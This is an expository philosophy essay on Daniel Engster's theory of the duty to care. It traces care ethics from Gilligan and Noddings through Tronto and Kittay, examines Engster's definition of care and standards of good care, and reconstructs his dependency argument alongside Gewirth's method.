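# Daniel Engster's Minimal Theory of the Duty to Care

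## Care ethics and the question of why anyone must care

Care ethics is a family of moral theories that start from people's needs, relationships and dependency on one another, rather than from rights or total welfare, as better-known theories do. It took shape in the United States in the early 1980s in the work of the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings, and has since spread to political theory, nursing, education and the treatment of animals. Since the early 2000s, the American political theorist Daniel Engster has worked on a question the founders left largely open, which is why anyone has to care for other people, and for strangers in particular. He defends a deliberately modest duty to care, on the grounds that everyone has depended on care and claimed it from others, so no one able to give care can consistently refuse it to people in need.

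The "have to" in that question implies a duty, which is stronger than a good reason. Chadha-Sridhar (2026) distinguishes the two in *Why Do We Owe Duties to Care?*. Someone may have excellent moral reasons to risk their life for a friend, and others may praise them for it, but nobody could fairly blame them for holding back, whereas failing in a duty warrants blame. Almost everyone agrees that caring is good, so a theory of the duty to care has to explain why not caring can be wrong.

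### Gilligan and Noddings

Gilligan was arguing with her mentor, Lawrence Kohlberg, who had described moral development as progress toward more universal and more principled thinking. When Kohlberg later included girls in his studies, they scored significantly lower than boys. Gilligan suspected that the scale was flawed. In *In a Different Voice* (1982) she discussed two children's answers to Kohlberg's "Heinz dilemma", in which a man must decide whether to steal an overpriced drug to save his sick wife. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, Jake treats the case like a maths problem and concludes that Heinz should steal the drug because life outranks property. Amy says he shouldn't, because prison would leave his wife in a new predicament, and she is confident that the druggist would change his mind once somebody explained the situation. Gilligan thought Amy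 was reasoning just as maturely as Jake, but about how to mend a set of relationships.

Critics pointed out that Gilligan drew on narrow groups, such as students at elite colleges and women considering abortion. This matters less for the moral theory than one might expect. Collins explains in *Care Ethics* that care ethicists want their theory to guide everybody, whatever their gender, and a way of reasoning can be sound no matter who tends to use it. The moral language Gilligan recorded already included a duty. Chadha-Sridhar notes that she defined its central problem as an "obligation to exercise care and avoid hurt". But a psychologist can only report that people feel such an obligation, which leaves open whether they really have it and why.

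Noddings (1984), in *Caring*, turned the voice into a moral philosophy. Her basic unit is the relation between a "one-caring" and a "cared-for". The one-caring is engrossed in the other person. She tries to grasp his reality from the inside, as nearly as she can, and then acts for him as though she were acting for herself. In one of Noddings's examples, a Mr Smith pays his elderly mother's nursing home bills but never visits, writes or telephones. Most people would hesitate to say that he cares. In another, a teacher who loves mathematics meets a student who hates it. If she sets out to make him love it too, she is projecting her own reality onto him. She would do better to ask how it feels to find the subject bleak, scary and boring, and to work from there. Noddings adds that if the other person never receives the caring, something is missing from the relationship.

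### Why Noddings kept care out of institutions

On this view, a caring government is hard to imagine, as Noddings said. One reason is that caring proper requires people to meet, although a person can "care about" strangers in the sense of being ready to care for whoever turns up. Another is that nobody can care for everyone. Noddings rejected "universal caring" for this reason, and because attempting it replaces care with abstract problem-solving and talk.

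Her remaining reason concerns rules. Many philosophers hold that if one person must do something, anyone in sufficiently similar conditions must do it too. Noddings denied this because so much depends on the particular people involved that conditions are rarely similar enough. Laws and policies have to be general, so they override the needs of individuals. She also distrusted principles on moral grounds, because people who think they hold a precious principle may come to devalue those who don't. She concluded that "no institution or nation can be ethical" (quoted in Engster, 2004, *Care Ethics and Natural Law Theory*).

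Engster reads this as a kind of philosophical anarchism, in which the caring person keeps her distance from law and politics and looks after her own circle. That is perhaps a little strong, since in the same book Noddings says that she will have to consider how people entrust, assign and monitor caretaking, and what a "caring school" might be. But her account does lean in the direction Engster describes.

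Her reasons depend heavily on her definition. If caring requires engrossment, neither a person nor a ministry can care for millions. Without that requirement, a public clinic that treats thousands of strangers well might count as caring for them. The worry about rules would still apply, but as a warning about how to write them.

### The complaints, and Tronto's reply

Engster collects critics' objections to the definition, of which the one about exploitation is probably the best known. Sarah Hoagland argued that if being moral means always being directed toward others, it is hard to tell apart from being exploited. Diemut Bubeck added that a carer who gives herself selflessly never asks who is doing the work, and that this is how women come to do so much of it.

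Other critics worried about the person receiving care. Robert Goodin warned that when two people merge into a "we", either can speak for both and so impose on the other. Julie White observed that Noddings treats needs as transparent to the carer, so the carer's interpretation prevails. These critics feared that the cared-for would lose themselves in the relationship, as others had feared for the carer. Both fears trace back to engrossment, which leaves too little distance between two people.

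Claudia Card objected that the theory makes our relations with most people in the world morally insignificant, because we will never meet them. In nursing, where the ethics of care had eager supporters, Nelson (1992) called the ethic "conceptually confused, dangerously narrow in scope, and ultimately exploitative" and recommended postponing the project indefinitely.

The most influential repair came from Joan Tronto, a political theorist, in her 1993 book *Moral Boundaries*. Tronto (2008), in *Defining Care*, an excerpt from that book, gives the definition that she devised with Berenice Fisher. Caring is a "species activity" that takes in everything people do "to maintain, continue, and repair our 'world'" so that they can live in it as well as possible. That world includes their bodies, their selves and their environment. (Engster and the encyclopedia both print "species of activity", which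 loses the suggestion that caring is something human beings do as a species.)

Tronto describes care as a practice that joins thought and action toward an end, with feeling as only one part. She divides the practice into four phases and illustrates them with people who are ill with AIDS. *Caring about* is noticing that someone too weak to move around may have trouble shopping and eating. *Taking care of* is accepting responsibility for the problem, which means finding a reliable source of food, coordinating volunteers and raising money. *Care-giving* is the volunteer bringing a meal to the person's door. *Care-receiving* is the recipient's response, without which nobody can tell whether the help has met the need. For example, someone with limited mobility may prefer to feed herself slowly, even though a volunteer with another client waiting could feed her faster.

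Tronto's definition lets her reply to each complaint. The carer's own body and self are part of the world that care maintains, so her needs count too. The receiver's response is part of the process, so a carer who misreads a need can find out. Care also need not be limited to two people. Tronto cites a survey of 186 non-industrialised societies, only five of which left children exclusively to their mothers. If several people can share the care of a child, an agency or a city can take on some of the phases, and the definition does not exclude institutions.

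The definition is imprecise. The encyclopedia reports the standard objection that it counts nearly every human activity as care. This is a bit unfair, because Tronto excludes play, the pursuit of pleasure, works of art and the marketing of new products. But her examples of successful care include a piano that sounds good again after tuning and starving children who look healthier after a meal. A parliament with a limited budget needs a way to rank the two, which the definition alone doesn't provide.

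Noddings also revised her view, accepting in *Starting at Home* (2002) that care ethics can guide social policy. She still held that nobody can care directly for everyone, but she gave more weight to caring-about because it helps create the conditions in which direct care can flourish. She later wrote about world poverty and global citizenship in the article *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*.

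### Two gaps

When Engster began to publish on care, the strict opposition between care and institutions had already weakened. In *Rethinking Care Theory* (2005), he wrote that the concept of caring was still too underdeveloped to support a political philosophy, and that nobody had fully explained why people are obligated to care.

The problem with the concept is visible in Tronto's own politics. She pictures a liberal democracy whose citizens are more caring and therefore ensure that everyone has good schools and health care. Engster objects that this amounts to saying that existing democracies would be more caring if people cared more. He wanted a definition specific enough to determine what a state must secure for each person.

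The more philosophical gap is the lack of an account of obligation. Tronto does state a principle, that one should care for those around one or in one's society. Collins comments that such principles may well be true but don't explain why we should care. Noddings came closer to an explanation. In her view, people remember the care they received, long to stay in caring relations, and want to think of themselves as caring. This may describe moral motivation quite well, but it offers little to someone who lacks that longing or feels it only toward family and friends. The philosopher Tom Regan, thinking of animals, asked what resources the ethic of care has to move people to consider those outside their existing circle. One could ask the same about human strangers.

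Engster's own first attempt did not fully close this gap either. In the 2004 article he argued that everyone needs community with others, that community depends on caring, and that whoever wants to live morally in a community should therefore care. He called care a "hypothetical imperative", meaning that it applies only to people who have a certain end, so anyone who doesn't share that end can disregard it. In his later work he looked for an argument that would also apply to people who would rather not care, and tried to base it on what they themselves have done as dependent creatures.

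### What dependency means

Dependency is the condition of needing another person's help to survive, develop or function. Ordinary cases are infancy and childhood, illness, disability and frail old age. The philosopher Eva Kittay calls these "inevitable dependencies" because they come with having a human body, and Engster adds periods of particular hardship. He also uses the idea more loosely to include the ways healthy adults rely on family and friends, and everyone who wants society to continue relies on someone to raise the next generation. This looser sense is easier to dispute, since many people would call such reliance ordinary cooperation, which they could not say of an infant's dependency.

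Care theorists nevertheless disagree a good deal about dependency, and van der Weele (2021), in *Four Paradigm Cases of Dependency in Care Relations*, suggests that they often have different people in mind: the infant, the physically disabled person, the profoundly intellectually disabled person or the refugee. A writer who thinks of infants will see dependency as universal and temporary, and care as obviously the right response. One who thinks of physically disabled adults may instead believe that society produces dependency by treating people who could run their own lives as though they couldn't.

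Engster makes a claim about every human being, so his reasoning relies heavily on infancy, the only case of dependency that includes everyone. This also distorts the account, because a theory based on infancy can easily leave out the many disabled people who, unlike infants, do not grow out of their dependency.

Vulnerability, a related idea, means being open to harm or unmet need, whether or not one currently depends on anyone. A fit thirty-year-old with savings may need no nursing today but could have a stroke tomorrow.

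### Engster's theory and where he set it out

Engster states the theory most compactly in *Care Ethics and Animal Welfare* (2006). He defines caring as directly helping others to meet their basic needs, develop and keep basic capabilities such as speech, movement and reason, and avoid or relieve unwanted pain. He argues that everyone has needed such help and, in seeking it, has at least implicitly claimed that capable people ought to help those in need. Everyone must therefore accept the same claim from others or contradict themselves. Engster calls this the principle of consistent dependency. The duty does not require anyone to accept serious danger, seriously compromise their long-term well-being or neglect people who already depend on them. People owe it to one another simply as human beings, but they take on duties of care to animals only by making them dependent, as they do with pets.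 On Engster's 2004 account, the duty also supports rights to such things as childcare, education, health insurance and leave for carers, with the state as caregiver of last resort. The purpose throughout is to enable people to survive, function and pursue an idea of the good life that they choose for themselves.

Engster developed this theory over some twenty years. In 2004 he borrowed an institutional framework from natural law theory, in 2005 he defined care and argued for the duty to provide it, and in 2006 he applied both the definition and the argument to animals. *The Heart of Justice* (2007) sets out the full theory, with chapters on domestic politics, economic justice, international relations and culture. Two books followed in 2015: *Justice, Care, and the Welfare State*, and *Care Ethics and Political Theory*, which he edited with Maurice Hamington. In 2019, as Chadha-Sridhar notes,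 he based the consistency argument on vulnerability instead of dependency. His latest article, *Does Care Need Completing?* (2026), returns to the old worry that care can be smothering. Kittay had proposed that care is good only if the recipient endorses it, explicitly or implicitly. Engster argues that this condition doesn't reliably protect against paternalism, and defends an objective standard of good care instead.

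## What counts as care and what makes it good

In Engster's theory, people can owe one another only what his definition of care covers. Care theorists had no settled definition, but Engster took most of them to agree that caring includes at least help with basic needs, basic capabilities and unwanted pain. In 2006, he made that minimum his whole definition.

The basic needs are food, clean water, clothing, shelter, rest, basic medical care, a clean environment and protection from harm. The basic capabilities are sensation, emotion, mobility, speech, reason, imagination, affiliation (the ability to form ties with others), and literacy and numeracy. Caring also includes helping people avoid harm and relieving unwanted suffering. Feeding the hungry, giving medicine to the sick, teaching a child to talk and helping a neighbour walk again after an accident are therefore all forms of care.

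Engster leaves people to choose their own idea of the good life, so a teacher who teaches a child to read has cared for her, whether the child later reads scripture or football reports.

The lists overlap slightly, since protection from harm is one of the needs and avoiding harm is listed again with pain. This isn't a problem, because an action only has to serve one of the aims to count as care. It matters more that the capabilities include emotion and affiliation, because critics have accused Engster of leaving out people's emotional lives.

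### How the wording changed

In *The Heart of Justice*, published the next year, Engster kept this structure but changed nearly every phrase. Randall's *Values in Good Caring Relations* (2018) and Steyl's *Towards an Aristotelian Theory of Care* (2019) quote the later wording.

| | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | "basic needs" | "vital biological needs" |
| Capabilities | "basic capabilities", including literacy and numeracy | "basic or innate capabilities", plus reading, writing and simple maths "in most societies today" |
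| Pain | "unwanted suffering and pain" | "unnecessary or unwanted pain and suffering" |
| Purpose | stated separately, as the general goal of caring | inside the definition: so that people can survive, develop and function in society |

Most of these changes are small, but some affect particular cases. "Vital biological needs" sounds narrower than "basic needs", since a widower's need for company is arguably basic but not obviously biological. The phrase about most societies makes literacy a local requirement. Someone living among herders who write nothing down can function well without reading, while an illiterate adult in Texas will struggle with the label on a medicine bottle.

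Someone other than the sufferer can judge whether pain is "unnecessary". An old man might think that aching hips are part of being old and never have thought of wanting relief. If a cheap drug would stop the ache, the ache is unnecessary, whatever he thinks. Under the 2006 wording, it is less clear that his pain is the kind that care is meant to relieve.

Read strictly, the purpose clause in the 2007 version excludes some actions that hardly anyone would deny are care. A hospice nurse who gives morphine to a man with two days to live is not helping him to survive, develop or function in society. Engster would presumably still count this as care, since relieving pain is one of his aims. The 2006 version handles the case better because its goal describes what caring is for in general, and each action doesn't have to meet it.

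### "Directly"

Much of the narrowness of Engster's definition comes from the word "directly". Without some such restriction, most of the economy would count as care. Clean water is on the list of basic needs, for example, and a plumber helps people to get it, as do the firm that makes the pipes and the bank that lends the firm money. Critics often object that Tronto's definition is too broad in this way. The philosopher Virginia Held gave retail sales, house construction and commercial cleaning as examples.

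Playing music usually doesn't count as care either, though for a different reason. A violinist can play directly to her audience, but she isn't normally meeting a need on the list. She would be meeting one if she used songs to help a stroke patient speak again.

Randall thinks Held's examples are weak, because shops and building sites do contain relationships that can go well or badly. He prefers a case adapted from John Rawls, in which a person devotedly counts and maintains a garden of a thousand blades of grass. She is maintaining her world, so Tronto's definition seems to include her, although moral theorists can learn nothing about care from what she does. Engster's definition excludes her because she isn't helping anyone.

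The limits of "directly" are harder to set. Sheltering someone is one of Engster's examples of caring, and building houses for sale apparently isn't. A carpenter who mends an old neighbour's roof after a storm seems to be sheltering him, even though she does the same carpentry when she builds houses for sale. The difference is that she is responding to a particular person's lack of shelter, rather than producing something that people may later use for shelter. This is probably the best reading of the word, though it leaves awkward cases, such as a canteen cook who feeds hundreds of children she never speaks to.

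### The manner of caring

In 2007, Engster named three virtues that should guide caring: attentiveness, responsiveness and respect. The definition in the table doesn't mention them, so on a natural reading, a nurse who feeds a patient roughly and without looking at him is still caring for him, though badly.

A carer can be responsive without doing everything she is asked. Engster had already explained in 2004 that she may question the needs someone expresses, or suggest others the person hasn't thought of. She may also refuse when helping would conflict with looking after herself or someone else. For example, a man recovering from a stroke may want his daughter to dress him, and she may tell him that he could manage the buttons himself. But she can't ignore his view of what he needs.

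Randall objects that these virtues belong to the individual carer, whereas Held looks at the relation between the people involved. The difference matters when working conditions are bad. A nurse with forty patients may be as attentive as possible, and her patients will still wait hours for help. Randall's own list is attentiveness, responsiveness, mutual concern and trustworthiness. He doesn't keep respect as a separate value, although Engster needs it more than any other virtue when he discusses paternalism.

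The definition also leaves out how the carer feels. Chadha-Sridhar (2026), in *The Legal Concept of Care*, finds that the ordinary concept covers actions, attitudes and dispositions, and that different areas of law cover different parts of it. Family law covers attitudes as well as actions, while medical law covers actions. Engster's definition, like medical law, covers actions. That suits a theory of duty, since people can usually make themselves help a stranger but can't make themselves fond of him.

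### When care becomes a duty

Engster (2006) argues that people can claim help from others only with what they "cannot reasonably achieve" alone, so not everything that counts as care is owed. Someone who cooks dinner for a healthy flatmate is helping him meet a basic need, which is kind, but she wouldn't wrong anyone by leaving him to cook for himself. If he has broken both wrists, he has a claim to her help.

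The word "reasonably" is important here. A man with a broken leg might be able to make himself a meal by hopping around the kitchen for two hours, but he would still need help.

Steyl reports that Diemut Bubeck, one of the critics of Noddings, thinks meeting a need that people could meet for themselves is a personal service, not care. She would call the flatmate's dinner a service, while Engster would call it care that nobody owes. They could agree about what the cook has to do, so their disagreement here is mostly about the word "care". Some of the larger disputes about Engster's definition are also mostly about wording.

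### The distressed friend

Suppose a woman's partner has left her, and a friend sits up with her until three in the morning, mostly listening. People would ordinarily call this a clear example of care. Critics object that Engster's definition excludes it, since the woman is fed, housed and healthy, and can speak, reason and do arithmetic as well as before.

The objection would fail for a child. Small children learn to feel and to trust people largely by being comforted, so a parent who soothes a crying toddler is developing two of the listed capabilities, emotion and affiliation. An adult already has these, but comfort from friends may still count as care because the definition also covers maintaining capabilities. Someone who grieves alone for a year, for example, can lose the habit of other people's company. But one bad night doesn't usually threaten anybody's capacity for friendship, so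 appealing to affiliation makes comfort count as care in serious cases but not in the ordinary one.

The relief of suffering looks more promising. Heartbreak is suffering, the woman doesn't want it, and her friend is relieving it about as directly as possible. Comforting her is care on the plain meaning of either version.

Critics reply that this depends on how broadly Engster understands suffering. If he means only the kind that ruins lives, he has added little to the list of vital needs, because going without food or shelter already ruins lives. If he means any unhappiness, people could owe each other a great deal of comforting, which is more than he wants his theory to require.

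This dilemma seems less serious than it sounds. Engster separately limits the duty to needs that people can't reasonably meet alone and that others can meet without serious sacrifice. Most everyday unhappiness passes without help, or with help from friends who are glad to give it. When someone is too distressed to cope alone, it isn't absurd to think that people nearby have a duty to help, and many people already believe they do. So Engster could accept the broad reading of suffering without asking much more of people.

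It is unclear whether Engster thinks that emotional suffering counts in general. Randall notes that Engster, discussing the public recognition that comes with legalising same-sex marriage, says that arguments about such symbolic recognition "fall outside the scope" of his theory. But exclusion from marriage hurts people emotionally, just as heartbreak does. Engster could reply that a change in the law does not directly help anyone. Still, if he thought that emotional suffering counted in general, one would expect him at least to ask how much of it the exclusion caused.

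Held avoids the difficulty by defining needs more broadly, to include "innumerable subtle emotional and psychological and cultural kinds" as well as simple ones such as enough calories to stay alive. Randall prefers her definition for this reason, though he admits it is unclear how care ethics should deal with cultural needs when people in the same society disagree about them.

### A lift to church

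Engster argues against wider definitions of care in his review of Stephanie Collins's 2015 book *The Core of Care Ethics*. Collins wants care to include the frivolous and life-enhancing things people do for one another, and she mentions that caring for a child might involve taking her to church. She also holds, roughly, that whoever is well placed to serve someone's important interests has a duty to do so.

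Engster imagines that a neighbour's child knocks on his door one morning and asks for a lift to church because her mother has had to go to work. He has a working car, he isn't ill, and his only plan is to watch sports on television. Driving her would be nice, but he doubts that he has a duty to do it. If he does, he would seem to have similar duties to help his other neighbours climb mountains, build model airplanes and prune their rose bushes, as long as they cared enough about these things. Collins also thinks that the duty sometimes requires people to form new relationships, so Engster might even have to look for neighbours who want this kind of help.

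Collins can reply that she gives an interest more weight the closer it comes to being a need, so roses would count for far less than hunger. She also recommends a "mature care" that avoids both selfishness and selflessness. Engster answers that this doesn't help in his example, where driving is almost no burden to him. He is right, at least if going to church counts as important.

The example challenges a broad view of what care includes only when that view is combined with a claim about when people owe care. Someone could accept that driving the child to church is care and deny that anybody owes it to her. Engster himself separates the two questions when he allows that cooking for a healthy adult is care but not a duty. So he has a good argument for keeping the duty narrow, but he could do that and still count a wide range of things as care, including an evening spent with a heartbroken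 friend.

If the child is six years old and her mother has gone to work, she may also be alone in the house. Engster's theory would then require the man on the sofa to help her, because it counts protection from harm as care. He would owe her adult supervision, though he could provide it while watching television.

### Steyl on intention

Steyl, who approaches the definition from the philosophy of action, counts an action as caring when its immediate aim is to meet a need. He borrows from the twentieth-century philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that what an agent is doing on purpose depends on the description under which she intends it. A man moving his arm up and down may, with that one movement, be working a pump, filling a household's water tank and poisoning the people inside. Similarly, a woman who bandages a wound may be caring for a patient while also doing her job, but she wouldn't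 be caring if she were bandaging it for fun.

Caring for someone doesn't require warmth. An apathetic nurse who tends her patients only to keep her job still intends to meet their needs, so she cares for them. Steyl and Engster agree up to this point, and Steyl quotes Engster's definition as one of many that identify care by its purpose.

They disagree about how much counts as a need. Steyl tests his account with two cases. In one, someone is working late and would love a slice of her favourite cake, so her partner buys her one. In the other, parents help their daughter write a college application, and she gets into a top university when she would otherwise have gone to a perfectly respectable one. Both actions seem caring, but nobody needed the cake or the more famous university.

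Steyl's solution is to define needs as the things a person can't flourish without. A flourishing life has to include some satisfied desires, though no particular one. Someone who loves reading is hardly worse off for missing out on one book, but her life would be worse if she never got any of the books she wanted. So buying her a novel can be an act of care, but helping someone commit murder can't be, because a good life wouldn't include murder.

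Engster would presumably leave out both the cake and the top university, which is reasonable for his purposes. Steyl is describing what kind of act caring is, and he says explicitly that leaving a good desire unsatisfied isn't always a failure to care. Engster needs a list that people can use to work out what they must do for strangers, and "whatever they need to flourish" would be very hard to use that way.

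A further question is whether someone who intends to help but fails has still cared. Kittay gives the example of someone who waters a parched plant with a clear liquid that turns out to be vinegar. She thinks most people would say that this person has failed to care for the plant. Steyl disagrees and cites a case from Collins in which two people each find an injured dog and drive it to a vet. One arrives in time, but the other gets stuck in traffic and arrives five minutes too late. It would be strange to say that only the first driver was caring, since only the traffic was different. Steyl would rather say that both cared and that one succeeded. On this view, we can still ask whether a wiser carer would have checked the liquid before giving it to the plant.

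Engster's phrase "everything we do directly to help" leaves open whether care must succeed. At least one philosopher takes him to require success, but Steyl thinks this is a mistake. The wording of the duty supports Steyl, because Engster says people should "endeavor" to provide care. On this reading, a stranger who did his honest best to help the dog, or a person, would have done what he owed. But if the person still needs help, others who can give it still have a duty to try.

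### Kittay's completion

Kittay thinks an act must succeed to count as care. Her daughter has cerebral palsy and intellectual disabilities, and Kittay has written about care as both a mother and a philosopher. Disabled people have long experience of carers who meant well and did harm. If good intentions were enough, these carers could still call what they did care, whatever the recipients thought of it.

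Kittay therefore gives the recipient a deciding role. In a 2016 interview in London, which Potma published in *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care*, she says that care is complete when what the carer does is "in some way endorsed by the person". She chose the phrase "taking up" because talk of receiving care makes people sound passive. She also denies that this is maternalism, since a maternalistic carer already knows what is good for the other person, whereas a carer whose care must be taken up has to find out what that person wants and needs.

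Seton Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, explains the reasoning behind this and rejects it. Kittay relies on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between task words, such as "searching", and achievement words, such as "finding". Someone can search for her keys without result, but she hasn't found them unless she has them. Kittay thinks that "care", in its full moral sense, is an achievement word, like "curing" as opposed to "treating", so the carer has only been trying to care until the other person takes up the action as care.

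Seton Bennett answers that caring is much more like treating. Unlike a cure, care has no natural end point. The vinegar example doesn't apply to people, because a plant gains nothing from good intentions, while a person may be glad of a sincere effort that doesn't work. Kittay herself concedes this last point. Doctors may also treat and cure a comatose patient's pneumonia without the patient ever knowing.

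Kittay told Potma that an unconscious person, such as someone in a coma, can't take up care consciously, but the body can. That answer covers the coma case, but it seems to give her standard two meanings, approval for people who are awake and medical success for people who aren't. When a body "takes up" antibiotics, the antibiotics have worked, but nobody has endorsed anything.

She thinks endorsement is necessary for care in the full sense but not sufficient. The carer must also aim at the person's flourishing and refuse immoral demands, including unjust demands on the carer.

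Engster doubts that Kittay's endorsement requirement protects people from paternalism, and in *Does Care Need Completing?* he adds that it doesn't reliably separate good care from bad either. If good care must have the recipient's endorsement, it can't be paternalistic, but only because Kittay has defined it that way. A carer on a ward still has to judge whether a patient has endorsed the care. Since Kittay allows the endorsement to be implicit, the person judging will often be the carer whose conduct is in question.

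This requirement could go wrong in several ways. A nursing home resident may thank the staff warmly because she depends on them for her next meal. Noddings, who had a similar requirement, allowed that people sometimes respond as though they felt cared for when they don't, and called this "ethical heroism". And someone who has always had poor care may endorse it because he has known nothing else.

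### Darwall's rational care

Engster takes his objective standard for good care from Stephen Darwall, an American moral philosopher, and amends it by adding attentiveness, responsiveness and respect. The standard is objective in the sense that the recipient's approval doesn't settle whether the care was good.

In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) tries to explain what it means for something to be good for a person. He argues that it can't mean getting what she values, or what she would value if she were rational, because people sometimes give up their own good for something they value more. For example, a parent may make sacrifices whose benefits will come only after her death. If her good were whatever she valued, she couldn't sacrifice it by acting on her values.

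Darwall proposes that something is good for a person if it would be rational to want it for her sake, insofar as one cares about her. He thus defines a person's good in terms of care, whereas most people would say that caring for someone means wanting what is good for her, which requires first knowing what her good is.

That would be circular if he then defined caring as wanting someone's good. He avoids this by treating care as a psychological state that people can recognise without a definition, much as they recognise fear. Care explains things that a bare wish for someone's welfare doesn't. Someone who cares about a miserable friend will feel sad on her behalf, not merely frustrated that a wish has gone unfulfilled.

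Darwall's theory doesn't list the things that are good for a person. He imagines a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two people might agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether this illusion is good for him. Darwall thinks they disagree about what one should want for the novelist's sake, and his definition alone doesn't settle which of them is right. So a standard of good care based on it needs further content. Engster's three aims could provide a minimum, because it is hard to imagine caring about someone and not wanting her to have food, the ability to speak and freedom from pain.

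Darwall distinguishes care, which is concern for a person's welfare, from respect, which recognizes her dignity and gives weight to what she wants, whether or not it is good for her. His example is a child who won't eat broccoli. A toddler's refusal matters only as a sign of what is good for him, for instance that forcing him would be upsetting. Once he has grown up, his refusal matters in itself, and a parent who still considers only his welfare is being paternalistic. So Darwall's account of care doesn't rule out paternalism on its own. Respect is needed for that, which is presumably why Engster has to bring it in.

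### A case where the standards disagree

One of Darwall's examples is a man with depression who prefers to sleep and be alone. He may agree that an evening with his friends would do him good, but he doesn't see why this should matter, since he doesn't think he is worth caring about.

Suppose his sister visits every evening. She brings food, opens the curtains and asks him to come out with two old friends. She never forces him. He finds the visits a nuisance and tells her so, and he never comes to see them as care.

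On Kittay's standard, the sister has not cared for him in the full sense, because he hasn't taken up what she does. Kittay's defenders might say that he endorses it implicitly by eating the food. But he may just be hungry, and if eating counts as endorsement, almost any feeding of a hungry person will meet the standard. They might also say that he will be grateful once he is well. Perhaps he will, but then the sister can't know for months whether she has been caring for him, and if he never recovers, she won't have been, however well she treated him.

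On Darwall's account, we judge her care by what it makes sense to want for this man for his own sake. That plausibly includes food, daylight and the company of his friends, and he half agrees. She is therefore caring for him well, which seems the better verdict. His complaints still matter as evidence. If he says that the visits exhaust him, an attentive sister might come every other day, or stay for ten minutes and not talk.

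The objective standard faces a harder problem if he tells her to stop coming altogether. Engster, unlike Darwall, counts respect as part of good care, and respect gives the brother's wishes weight even when following them is bad for him. If his wish is decisive, his sister may have to stay away to care for him well, although he will be worse off. The recipient's will would then have much of the authority Kittay wanted to give it. If respect only affects how she cares for him, she may keep visiting as long as she is polite, and he could fairly call that paternalism. Which answer is right depends partly on how ill he is and whether he can still decide such things for himself. His sister has to judge this too, and she may get it wrong.

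## The argument from dependency to duty, step by step

Most people would say that the sister owes her depressed brother some care, if only because he is her brother. Engster wants an argument showing that a stranger living next door would owe him care too. He has tried twice to make one, and the problems with his first argument help explain the form of the second.

### The 2004 argument

Engster began his 2004 argument with two philosophers who had revived natural law theory, which traditionally derives morality from human nature. Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities she considers central to a human life, including bodily health, practical reason and play. She argues that every government should give its citizens the chance to exercise each of them up to some threshold. John Finnis has a similar list of basic goods, including life, knowledge, sociability and religion. Engster liked the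 political institutions they proposed, but thought neither had shown why anyone must help other people obtain these capabilities and goods.

In Engster's reconstruction, Nussbaum argues that we must support other people's basic capabilities because otherwise we fail to treat them with the dignity human beings deserve. This argument works only if we already have a duty to treat people with dignity. Earlier natural law theorists could say that God or nature commanded this. Nussbaum's theory is secular, so someone can accept her whole list of capabilities and still ask why he should pay for his neighbours' children to acquire them.

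Finnis argues that the duty follows from thinking clearly about what to do. If health and knowledge are good, they are good whoever has them, and the mere fact that you and I are different people is no reason to count my well-being for more. He allows people some preference for themselves, but once they have a modest share of the basic goods, they have to promote those goods in others too. Engster replies that favouring some people is unreasonable only if everyone is alike in the relevant respects. An aristocrat who thought his own kind superior to peasants could look after aristocrats first without contradicting himself. The aristocrat would be wrong, but Finnis would need an argument for equality to show this. Engster thinks Finnis has instead built equality into his definition of being reasonable.

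Nussbaum could answer that every moral theory has to start somewhere, and that human dignity is a good place. She may be right, but then her theory can't persuade someone who asks why he has any duty at all. By the same standard, Engster's own argument must not assume the duty as a premise.

In 2004, Engster argued that people need community and that community depends on caring, since somebody has to raise children into adults who can cooperate and keep their agreements. Because caring means respecting and fostering other people's basic goods, he concluded that people ought to respect and foster them. He quoted the philosopher Annette Baier, who called it "at best churlish, at worst manifestly unjust" to live off other people's caring and contribute none. But he admitted that many people ignore the practices of care every day without putting society in danger of collapsing soon. He therefore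 called care a hypothetical imperative for anyone who aims to live in a moral community.

### Why a conditional duty is too weak

A man might want the benefits of society, such as shops, roads and a doctor when he is ill, and be happy to let others do the caring that sustains it. He wants to live in a community but doesn't particularly care whether it is a moral one. Engster's 2004 argument gives him no reason to care for anyone. Engster could reply, as Baier does, that free riding is unjust, but that principle of fairness would need its own defence. If Engster said that the man ought to want a moral community, he would be assuming a duty, as he accused Nussbaum of doing.

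A conditional duty also does little for the person in need. Suppose the man finds his neighbour on the stairs with a broken hip and steps over her. If care is only a means to an end he may not have, it is hard to see what complaint she could make against him.

Miller (2005) argues that care ethics in particular needs something stronger, because care ethicists tend to assume that people will respond to one another's needs, but indifference to need is widespread. If the theory rests on the observation that many people, often women, do care, then women's large share of caring work is merely a social fact, whereas a duty that applies to everyone makes that share a moral question. Some of the men who leave the work to women are then presumably failing in their duty.

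### Gewirth's method

Engster borrowed the method for his new argument, which he first defended in *Rethinking Care Theory*, from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth tried to derive a moral principle from the fact that people act. His obstacle was Hume's Law, the principle that no "ought" follows from an "is". For example, if most people in a country want blasphemy to be a crime, it doesn't follow that it should be one.

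Gewirth got around this with the *dialectically necessary method*. He started from value judgements that people themselves must make if they act at all, whether or not they would put them into words or agree with them if asked. A burglar who breaks into a house to steal silver must think the silver is worth having, at least in the sense that he wants it. In *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, Beyleveld describes a principle with this kind of necessity as a strict requirement of an agent's understanding of himself as an agent.

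According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, the burglar, like anyone else who acts, has to accept the following claims in turn:

1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, because I can't achieve my purposes without them.
2. So I must have them.
3. So other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. So I have a right to them.
5. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent, so all agents have it.

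The right in claim 4 is *prudential*, meaning that the burglar claims it to protect his own interests. Claim 5 is moral because it also protects the people he was about to steal from. Gewirth called the resulting principle the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires everyone to act in accordance with other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. These two things are "generic" because every kind of action needs them. The principle includes a duty to help people who can't secure freedom and well-being by their own efforts, if helping doesn't require a comparable sacrifice.

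According to the encyclopedia, Gewirth proved only that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have these rights. Gewirth thought this was enough, because someone who can't reject a principle without contradicting himself has as good a reason to follow it as anyone could give him.

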